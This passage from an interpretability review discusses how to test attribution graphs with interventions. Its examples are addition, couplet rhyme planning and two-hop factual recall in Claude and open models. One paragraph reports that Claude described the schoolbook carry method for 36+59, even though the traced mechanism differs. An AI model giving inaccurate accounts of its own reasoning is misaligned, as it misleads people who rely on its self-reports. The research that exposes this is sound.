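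Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it limits indirect effects. The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default but also offers constrained patching. Anyone reporting a result from the library should therefore state the patching method, layers and strengths. For example, Hanna and colleagues report that in a test on Gemma 2 they patched layers 16 to 21, multiplied one group of features by −4 and set another to 10 times its original value.

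### Which confirmations are nearly automatic

Suppose that, according to a graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C raises the score of the answer. If a researcher suppresses A and B falls, this does little to confirm the graph, because the calculation that produced the edge from A to B nearly guarantees that B will fall.

For example, if A contributes 2 to B's input and everything else contributes 1, the total is 3. Reversing A changes its contribution to −2 and the total to −1, which switches B off. This calculation uses only what A writes, what B reads and the recorded attention patterns. It would give the same result even if the original model's MLP layers worked differently from the transcoder.

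Ameisen and colleagues call such direct effects nearly forced when attention is frozen. The effects are certain if the patch ends at the layer B reads from. If B reads from a later layer, mechanisms that the graph misses can still overwhelm the effect. Testing whether C and the output also change is more informative, because the original model's own layers then have to pass the change on.

For the acronym prompt, the possible results of suppressing "Digital" range from uninformative to quite informative:

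| Result | How informative it is |
|---|---|
| "say D_" falls, and it reads from the last patched layer | Not at all, because the method guarantees it |
| "say D_" falls, and it reads from a later layer | Somewhat, because unpatched layers could have cancelled the effect |
| "say DA_" falls after the patched range | More, if the change has to pass through "say D_" |
| "say _A" stays the same | Useful, because it shows that the intervention was specific |
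| The model no longer writes "DAG" | Most, because the output doesn't depend on how the transcoder measures features |

Direct edges can make the later rows of the table harder to interpret. In the acronym graph, each group of features also has a direct edge to the output, so suppressing "Digital" would lower the score of "DAG" a little even without the intermediate steps. A researcher can get the size of this direct effect from the graph's weights and check whether the observed fall is larger.

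Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. A change in feature C is harder to interpret because C's activation is measured with the transcoder. But a change in the output doesn't show which route produced it, so supporting a claim about intermediate steps requires both kinds of measurement.

### The addition of 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The feature graph for this prompt has several parallel routes. Some estimate the size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for that combination, which feeds "sum near 92". Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for 6 + 9, which feeds "sum ends in 5". Together, the two sum features support the answer 95.

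Ameisen and colleagues call the combination features lookup table features and show why the features need such a step. A feature's input is a sum of contributions, so on an addition problem it has the form $g(a) + h(b)$, and

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

If a feature gets its input directly from the two numbers, and that input exceeds its threshold on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also exceed the threshold on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature that is active for every sum of 5 and no other sum therefore needs intermediate features that respond to particular combinations of numbers.

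The researchers reversed each supernode in turn. Reversing either last-digit feature suppressed the lookup feature for 6 + 9, "sum ends in 5" and "sum ends in 95", but left "sum near 92" mostly intact. Reversing the features for the approximate size of either number suppressed the rough estimate but left the last-digit route largely unaffected. This is good evidence for parallel routes, because the reversals changed features further along the same route and had little effect on the other route.

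The answers are harder to interpret, and a simple reading fits one but not another. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it took the tens digit from the rough estimate and the last digit from adding the remaining 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). Suppressing "ends in 9" should then leave 6 + 6 = 12 and produce 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against taking this sort of arithmetic too seriously.

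The graph did predict that the last digit would become unreliable and the tens digit would stay the same, and both answers fit that prediction. But the graph gave no clear reason to expect an 8. If the last digit were random, the doubling rule would get at least one of the two answers right about a fifth of the time.

Suppressing features further along the routes spread the model's predictions over a range of numbers. The range covered about five numbers when the researchers reversed the lookup features for 6 + 9. It was wider when they reversed the "sum ends in 95" feature, perhaps because the "sum near 92" feature was still active.

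Lindsey and colleagues also tested the lookup feature by replacing it with one that should produce a particular digit. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in some academic citations, where the model has to predict a publication year. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before its first volume, so the last digit again comes from 6 + 9. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This result is stronger evidence than the 98, because the new digit followed from the account before the test and the test used a different kind of text. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output and changed the prediction mainly through later features.

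When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the answer on this longer prompt and found the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of that method. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. The interventions give some support to the graph over the model's account. If the tens digit depended on a carried 1, disrupting the last digits might have turned 95 into a number in the eighties, but the tens digit stayed at 9 both times. This result isn't decisive, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also carry a 1.

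### How well graphs predict interventions overall

Case studies can't show how often a graph's predictions hold, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature separately and measured the change in the output distribution with KL divergence. A feature's influence, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using influence to prune graphs.

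For each pair of features, they then measured how much ablating the earlier one changed the later one, relative to its original activation, and compared this change with the earlier one's influence on the later one in the graph. The Spearman correlation between influence and change was 0.72 on average. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 if pairs with more influence always showed larger changes, and 0 if the rankings were unrelated.

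A correlation of 0.72 means that the graph is a fairly good guide to which pairs matter most. It doesn't show that the graph gets the size of an effect right, and it doesn't test the sign, because the researchers ignored whether each change was positive or negative. Each patch covered the ablated feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the direct effects were close to automatic. The correlation for indirect effects alone could be lower.

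To measure the mechanistic faithfulness of the local replacement model as a whole, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed it and the original in the same way, with attention frozen in both, and subtracted each model's normal activations from its perturbed ones. This gives the change in the replacement model, $\boldsymbol\delta_R$, and in the original, $\boldsymbol\delta_O$, at every later layer. They compared the directions of these changes by cosine similarity:

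$$\cos(\boldsymbol\delta_R,\boldsymbol\delta_O)=\frac{\boldsymbol\delta_R\cdot\boldsymbol\delta_O}{\|\boldsymbol\delta_R\|\,\|\boldsymbol\delta_O\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their sizes. The normalised squared error also depends on their sizes, and is 1 for a model that predicts no change.

One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because two changes of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so the match is only approximate even after one layer.

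The predicted direction of the change gets gradually less accurate over later layers as discrepancies compound, and the predicted size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation denominators cause the errors in size, since the original model recalculates them after a perturbation. Larger transcoders reconstruct the original model's activations better, but they predicted direction slightly less accurately and had worse errors in size. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions about interventions. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, but errors built up slightly faster over several layers in the largest ones.

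These results seem at odds with the success of the case studies, which often involve effects many layers later. This is probably partly because the case studies use an easier test. They usually change a whole supernode at once and check only whether later supernodes and the output move in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues say that a graph should ideally predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature, but that theirs predict such effects reasonably well only a few layers ahead.

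Sparse features are hard to predict partly because they can switch on or off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports tests on five pairs of sparse autoencoders for small models, each of which keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. Ablating one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. An attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active after an intervention.

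For one pair, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. Li reduced the error to 0.121 by using the predicted scores to reselect the active features. However, these more accurate feature predictions were worse at predicting the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change than the model made. Transcoder features also have thresholds, so a large change in feature activations may overstate how much changed inside the model.

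### Reversed activations, chosen layers and unnatural states

Ablating a feature often fails to change the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues often reverse its activation or multiply it by a larger negative number. When they add a feature from another prompt, they often set it well above its typical level. They call these choices ad hoc, and explain that they use strong interventions because an experiment captures only part of a mechanism even when the graph is right. For example, constrained patching leaves out whatever a feature writes after the last patched layer.

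Groups also need different intervention strengths because they differ in size. In the acronym graph, "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. Reversing "say _A" changed the output only slightly, but multiplying it by −5 changed it noticeably.

The effect of a patch also depends on which layers it covers. Features for "Analytics" act on the output mostly through features at layer 13 and beyond. As a patch that starts at layer 1 extends to later layers, its effect should level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because the patch starts to hold constant the layers that would have passed the effect on. The features in a supernode write to different layers, so no single range of layers suits all of them.

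Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to find out whether a feature can have an effect, but it overstates how reliably the graph predicts one. Suppose suppressing a feature lowers the answer's score by 0.1 with each of nine ranges and by 2 with the tenth. Reporting only the tenth would omit nine results that might count against the graph. Readers need all ten to check whether the effect appears where the graph predicts.

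Strong interventions may also put the model into states that it never reaches in normal use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of experiments by Lindsey and colleagues that multiply feature values by up to 15. They tested three common kinds of intervention, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

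Even patching in a normal value can do this. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius 1. A researcher takes the first value from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). Each value is normal, but together they give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

Grant and colleagues say that such departures can be harmless if they don't affect later layers. They can also mislead by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. For example, a feature might never exceed 5 on ordinary text, while a later neuron responds only when the feature exceeds 10. Setting the feature to 20 activates the neuron, which might then produce the answer the researcher predicted. The intervention would seem to confirm the graph, although the model never reaches the answer that way by itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard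 to detect, because in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Under this standard, an explanation must predict how an intervention changes the output, to within a stated tolerance. The training process must also expose the model to the altered states or explicitly prepare it for them. If the intervention changes a concept's activation, the new value must be within the range observed for that concept or be sampled for it.

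By this standard, every reversed transcoder activation is invalid, because these features never go below zero. Setting a feature to zero keeps it within its range, and so does raising it to a level it reaches on ordinary text. But the circle example shows that checking each feature separately isn't enough, because values that are each normal can form an abnormal combination.

Madsen and colleagues designed the standard for models with built-in, labelled concepts, such as their own Steerling-8B. Applying it strictly to an ordinary model could rule out the only interventions strong enough to change the answer. A practical compromise is to report results within the normal range first, then those at greater strengths. A small but measurable fall in the logit difference at a normal strength may be better evidence than a new answer that appears only at 15 times the usual activation.

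### Useful controls

A large intervention may change the output regardless of which features it uses. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, controlled for this in 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B. They suppressed features for one set of facts and amplified features for another, then checked whether the model gave the corresponding new answer. They compared the results with interventions on random features, matched to the original set by number in each layer, and on the most influential features in the graph, added until their total influence matched that of the original set.

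On questions about US state capitals, the labelled groups produced the intended answer for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for the random features and 4.2% for the influential ones. The labels therefore carried information beyond the number of features and their influence. The 72.8% is weaker evidence of reliability, because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of features worked. Results also varied by subject, and on questions about painters the labelled groups succeeded for 18.9% of pairs, compared with 1.1% for the random features.

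In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. A fall in the original answer's score is weak evidence for a label, because many kinds of disruption can cause it. A switch to an answer predicted in advance is much harder to produce by accident. Birardi and Paulo also let the attention patterns change, so they did not force any direct effects.

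Comparing equal numbers of features can be misleading if some have much larger activations. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports that steering the features with the highest attribution scores in a vision model changed a target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features. But the interventions on the high-scoring features were also about four times as large. Per unit of intervention, their effect was about 10 times that of the random features, down from about 33 times. The difference is still large, but much of the original gap came from the strength of the interventions.

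A dose curve shows an intervention's effect at a range of strengths. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for antonyms with features for synonyms in English, French and Chinese, they set the synonym features to six times their activation on the original synonym prompt, which they acknowledge is unnatural. But the intervention began to work at about four times that activation in all three languages, so the result is less likely to depend on the particular strength they chose.

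Birardi and Paulo amplified features by a factor of 20 by default, but most of their successes clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. Weaker amplification could leave the original answer in place, and stronger amplification could disrupt the text. They searched for the best strength separately for each pair and ran the same kind of search for the random features. The same precaution would help with layers. If a researcher reports the best result from ten layer ranges for the labelled features, they should also report the best of ten for the random features.

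## Rhyming: testing whether a model plans its last word

A model completing a couplet could improvise the rhyme at the end of the second line, or it could plan the last word in advance and write towards it. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026), call the second strategy latent planning, because the plan exists only in the model's activations and not in its text. They set two conditions:

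- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word or concept.

Suppose a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" and already represents "Austin" when it reaches "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model meets the first condition. It meets the second only if the representation also helps produce "is". That is unlikely, because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

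Researchers can easily mistake a model's memory of a rhyme sound for planning. A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line still uses the sound of the first line's last word, which it can retrieve at that point. Changing the stored sound will therefore change the rhyme whether or not the model plans.

| Experiment | If the model improvises the rhyme | If the model plans the last word |
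|---|---|---|
| Change the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line | The ending changes | The ending changes |
| Suppress one candidate word at the line break | The ending stays the same | The line ends in another word |
| Read the middle of the line after the ending has changed | It doesn't lead up to the new ending | It leads up to the new ending |

### Candidate words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

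Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the word "rabbit" in Claude's couplet about the carrot. Important features were active on the line-break token, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" fed features on that token for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These fed "say rabbit" features just before the last word.

The researchers then suppressed and injected features at the line break, and both changed the probabilities of the last word. To check whether the position mattered, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from another poem, repeating this at each token in turn. It worked only at the line break. The suppression is weak evidence that position matters, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break, so there was little to suppress elsewhere. The injection is more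 informative, since "green" could in principle have acted from any position.

In the graph for the earlier word "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break fed into features that are active before comparisons, and these promoted "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending.

Finally, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. If each word was injected into each poem, there were 50 trials, and the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The model often used the injected word even when it didn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "Claude", for example, it wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit." One of the lines printed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may push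 the line towards the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

### What injection and suppression show

The 70% figure measures how well an injected feature controls the line, not how often Claude plans without intervention. A strong enough signal for a word might produce that word even in a model that normally improvises. Hanna and Ameisen found something like this when they steered Qwen-3 models with features for particular words on fragments of children's stories. The models often produced those words, although nothing had to rhyme.

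Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. This comes closer to a rate of planning, but the true rate could be higher if the transcoder has no feature for some planned words, a possibility the researchers mention, or lower if some of the features are active but have no effect on the line.

Suppression is better evidence because it removes something the model itself produced. On the carrot couplet, it supports both conditions. The graph had already shown "habit" as the other candidate, so there was reason to expect that ending before the experiment. The new line also leads up to its last word, with "a powerful" before "habit" where the original had "like a starving" before "rabbit". The main doubts are that the suppression pushed features below any value they normally take, and that the detailed tests cover only one couplet.

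To estimate how often Claude plans, a researcher would have to run the suppression test on a random sample of poems. For each poem, the researcher would set the features for the expected last word to zero at the line break, resample the line many times, and check whether both its ending and its middle change more than they do in ordinary resampling. The estimate would be the number of poems where both change, divided by the number sampled, including those with no candidate features.

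Other models may write the same couplet without planning its last word. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it represented a later word and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one word in between, and removed the later word. They found no such feature at any step of the line. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

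The same criteria did detect planning when this model wrote code. In one program, the model had to sort a list by the second element of each item, which needs the index "1". Suppressing a feature for "1" several tokens before the "1" was due made the model close the bracket instead of writing the sorting rule. So the couplet probably didn't fail because the criteria are impossible to meet. But the search covered only enough features to recover 60% of each prediction, so it could have missed a plan among the features it left out.

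### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, replaced the transcoder with a simpler method that they could apply to many models. They collected 1,050 first lines from 10 rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of families, they averaged the model's activations over 85 lines from each and took the difference:

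$$\mathbf{s}_{A\to B} = 1.5\,\left(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_B - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_A\right)$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_A$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_B$ are the average activations at one layer and one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break. They added $\mathbf{s}_{A\to B}$ at only that position in a new first line from family $A$, then let the model write the second line.

They measure forward planning by how often the steered line ends in a word from family $B$. In nearly all models, this happened about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of two small models that rhyme poorly even without steering. The researchers used the layer and position where steering worked best for each model and pair, so the steered rates are best-case rates.

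This measure can't distinguish planning from improvisation when the steering acts on the last word of the first line. If someone changes the activations at "brick" to resemble those at "pain", a model that looks back for a rhyme only when it reaches its own last word will also end on "rain".

The measure of backward planning is more useful. The researchers took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word and the first line, and had the model supply a new last word. Without the first line, the model should produce an "-ick" word more often than chance only if the rest of the second line leads towards one. The researchers estimated chance from how often the other rhyme families appeared. Every model scored above chance, and larger and instruction-tuned models generally did better.

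Subject matter could explain part of that result. A first line about darkness that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, where "light" is a natural last word whether or not the model planned it. Steering helps to rule this out because it changes the target rhyme while the first line stays the same. Steered lines led to the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

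In Gemma2 9B, the researchers traced how changing the planned rhyme affects the words before it. After "And stood for years, enduring", the unsteered model is more likely to continue with "every trick" than "sun and rain". Steering towards "-ain" reverses this, raising the logit difference in favour of "sun and rain" from −2.6 to 5.48. Patching only two attention heads, without steering, raised it to 4.61, which is 89% of the change produced by steering. Across four examples, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the change. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they contribute significantly only at certain points, usually towards the end of the second line. The plan may therefore affect only the last few words.

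Maar and colleagues also used questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" made the model write "a" more often and "an" less often, before it had written the noun.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left when 4 out of 7 are lost. When they steered it towards the answer "1", it wrote the wrong verb, "is", in 93% of samples and the wrong number, "1", in 58%. The steering must have changed something about the number directly, not only through the verb, because the model never answered "1" when the researchers put "is" into the prompt without steering. This was a favourable example, and on most of the other prompts steering rarely changed the number.

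### Planning one word ahead in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder circuits to study five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their three simple tasks require the model to anticipate a word in order to choose the right form of the word before it.

| Choice | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "Someone who handles financial records is", then "an accountant" | The 14B model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a" |
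| "is" or "are" | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", then "is 1" | From 8B upwards, the models were always right, while the 4B model scored just below chance on "is" |
| "el" or "la" (Spanish) | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es", then "el pulpo" | No model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it |

The small models can often work out the later word but fail to make the earlier words fit it. For example, they can do the subtraction correctly and still write "there are 1 dog". In terms of the two conditions, they may have a representation that leads to "1", but it doesn't lead to the matching verb, "is".

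In the 14B model's circuit for the accountant example, features for "accountant" feed features that promote "an". Across the models, setting such planning features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely on examples that a model had got wrong. Amplifying random features didn't help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all later features, so the planning features act largely through those later features. This is good evidence of planning one word ahead.

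### Why Qwen-3's couplets look improvised

Hanna and Ameisen tested couplets using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its circuits resemble improvisation, in that the model looks up the rhyme sound late. Near the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line ending cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound.

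Interventions support this account. When, early in the second line, the researchers amplified the features for an approaching line ending, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. When they suppressed these features on couplets the models had originally rhymed, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, although their lines remained fluent.

The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models ended the second line on the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning by the definition above. The middle of the second line also changed, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed more than ordinary sampling would explain.

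But the changed words may not lead up to the new rhyme. To test whether they did, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the steered line, then had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the changed words led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when finishing the steered line, but it produced it equally often for both. This is strong evidence against reading any change in the middle of a line as backward planning.

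Some circuits in the larger models contained a feature for a particular word shortly before that word appeared, such as a feature for "night" before the phrase "in the night". Steering with these features sometimes made a model write a suitable phrase leading up to the word. But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the words before it to fit.

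All three main studies found that interventions at the end of the first line can change how the second line ends, and the two studies of open models found that this works better in larger models. The three studies differ on what the model represents at the end of the first line and on how much that representation affects the rest of the second line.

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
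|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6B to 14B |
| What the intervention changes | Particular words | Mostly rhyme sounds | Mostly rhyme sounds |
| Middle of the line | Leads up to the new word | Leads towards the rhyme more than chance | Changes, but doesn't favour the new rhyme |

Maar and colleagues tried steering models towards a particular word, either "night" or "light". Steering changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models. That would fit the result for Claude, but the studies also used different methods, so size may not fully explain the difference.

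The disagreement about backward planning probably comes partly from the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight tendency in the remaining words could be detectable against chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so the model could still look back for a rhyme, which may have hidden a similar tendency. Maar and colleagues therefore used a weaker standard to conclude that planning is present from 1 billion parameters than Hanna and Ameisen, who found little of it in couplets at 14 billion. Running both tests on the same lines from the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests.

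### Where the model reads the rhyme

In Claude, the intervention worked at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The location matters because the last word contains the rhyme sound whether or not the model plans, while the line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from somewhere else.

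Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested both positions in three model families. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's activations. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced all the activations at one position with those from a prompt with a different rhyme, and counted how often the model used the new rhyme.

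| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break, although the probes could also find it in the largest Qwen and Llama models. The exact rates are uncertain because each figure comes from 100 samples but only five pairs of prompts. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between 67% and 2% or less.

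This is a reason for caution with newer tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. Anthropic reports that it shows Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". Like a probe, such a tool gives evidence only of what the activations contain.

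Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching the information these heads carry produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% for patching the whole activation at the best single layer. They acknowledge that information might influence the model when inserted but play no part when the model writes normally.

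Maar and colleagues found that the same model still rhymed and planned well when they blocked attention to either the line break or the last word, but not when they blocked both. The line break is therefore not necessary for the rhyme, because the last word can serve as a backup. The line break does seem to contribute, though, since the middle of the line led most strongly towards the rhyme when the model could attend to both the line break and the last word.

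A position sweep can also produce a sharp peak unrelated to planning. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, repeated the Claude sweep on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt ended "And found a hidden passage", leaving only the rhyme word to write. Injecting a feature for "around" at the last position gave that word a probability of 0.457, compared with about 0.00000005 at every other position. The first version of the paper presented this as replicating the planning site found in Claude. According to a July 2026 correction, the effective position is the final token of the prompt, and the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models. An injection just before the rhyme word can change that word even in a model that improvises, so a sweep is evidence of planning only if it peaks while the model still has other words to write before the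 rhyme.

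## Factual recall: testing an intermediate step

To recall a fact, a model has to combine the subject of the prompt with the property requested. Some questions also require an intermediate fact that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as which state contains Dallas. Testing whether the model uses that intermediate fact is harder than testing recall of a fact it can retrieve directly.

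### A fact that takes one step

The small model 18L gives "basketball" a 65% probability as the next word after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, one path starts at "plays" and "sport" and leads to features for naming a sport, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at "Michael Jordan" and leads to features for discussions of basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some groups of features, including "Michael Jordan", also have direct edges to the answer.

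Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group strongly affected the logit of "basketball" but had comparatively little effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the Jordan path also strongly affected the answer. These results are consistent with two parallel paths to the answer.

The small effects between the groups are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experiment froze the attention patterns. "Sport" comes after "Jordan" in the prompt, so information about Jordan can reach it only through attention. If the name normally changes which tokens the attention heads attend to, this experiment could not detect that effect.

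The "basketball" logit alone also doesn't show how the two paths differ, since both raise it. The difference between the "basketball" and "football" logits allows a more specific test. According to the graph, suppressing the "sport" features should lower both logits, while suppressing the Jordan path should lower "basketball" and raise "football". Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore record both logits.

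The graph gives little detail on how the model recognises Jordan. One supernode combines features for "Michael", the full name and other celebrities. Recognition affects whether the model answers at all, as well as which sport it names, since Claude tends to decline such questions about people it doesn't know.

### The middle step from Dallas to Austin

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "say Austin". The graph also contains a path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

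Researchers tested this by reversing groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "Dallas" features lowered the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" lowered the activity of "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

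This is good evidence that the model handles the place and the type of answer separately. But it doesn't show that "Texas" contributes to the answer, because suppressing "Dallas" removes the start of both the two-step route and the shortcut.

The researchers therefore intervened on the middle step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find "California" features. Then, in the original prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", as the two-step account predicts.

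The swap doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the shortcut. Suppose the "Texas" step adds 2 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 3. If a researcher sets "Texas" to zero and "California" features add 2 to "Sacramento", "Austin" still has the higher logit, 3 to 2. But if the researcher flips the sign of "Texas" instead, the logit of "Austin" falls to 3 − 2 = 1, and the model answers "Sacramento". The swap would then succeed even though the shortcut contributed 3 of the original 5 points.

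Comparing two ablations would give a better estimate. Setting "Dallas" to zero should remove both the two-step route and the shortcut, while setting "Texas" to zero should remove only the two-step route. If no backup mechanism takes over, the extra drop in the "Austin" logit when "Dallas" is removed would roughly measure the shortcut's contribution.

Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in places that are not US states. Some of these swaps required stronger injections, which the researchers suggest is because the new features fit less naturally into a circuit already set up for a state. The middle step may therefore be less general than a slot that accepts any place with a capital. The stronger injections also make these swaps weaker evidence.

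### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

The swap resembles a more formal test called an interchange intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it as fixing a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. The two-step account can be written as a small algorithm:

$$\text{state} = f(\text{city}), \qquad \text{answer} = g(\text{state},\ \text{question})$$

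The researcher chooses a base prompt and a source prompt, takes the state from the source, and keeps everything else from the base. In the algorithm, this gives

$$\text{answer} = g\big(f(\text{city}_{\text{source}}),\ \text{question}_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The researcher replaces the network activations thought to represent the state with their values from the source run. If the explanation is right, the network should give the same answer as the algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues reversed "Texas" features and chose how strongly to activate "California" ones, so their swap is not strictly an interchange intervention.

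The most informative pairs ask different questions, as these predictions show:

| Base prompt asks for | Source prompt asks for | Predicted answer to the base prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Capital of the state containing Oakland | Sacramento |
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Largest city in the state containing Oakland | Sacramento |
| Largest city in the state containing Dallas | Capital of the state containing Oakland | Los Angeles |
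| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Capital of the state containing Houston | Austin |

If the exchanged activations represented the answer instead of the state, the first pair would still produce "Sacramento". But the second would produce "Los Angeles" and the third "Sacramento", both contrary to the prediction. The Houston pair tests whether the exchange disrupts the answer when the state is the same.

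Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If the answers always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way.

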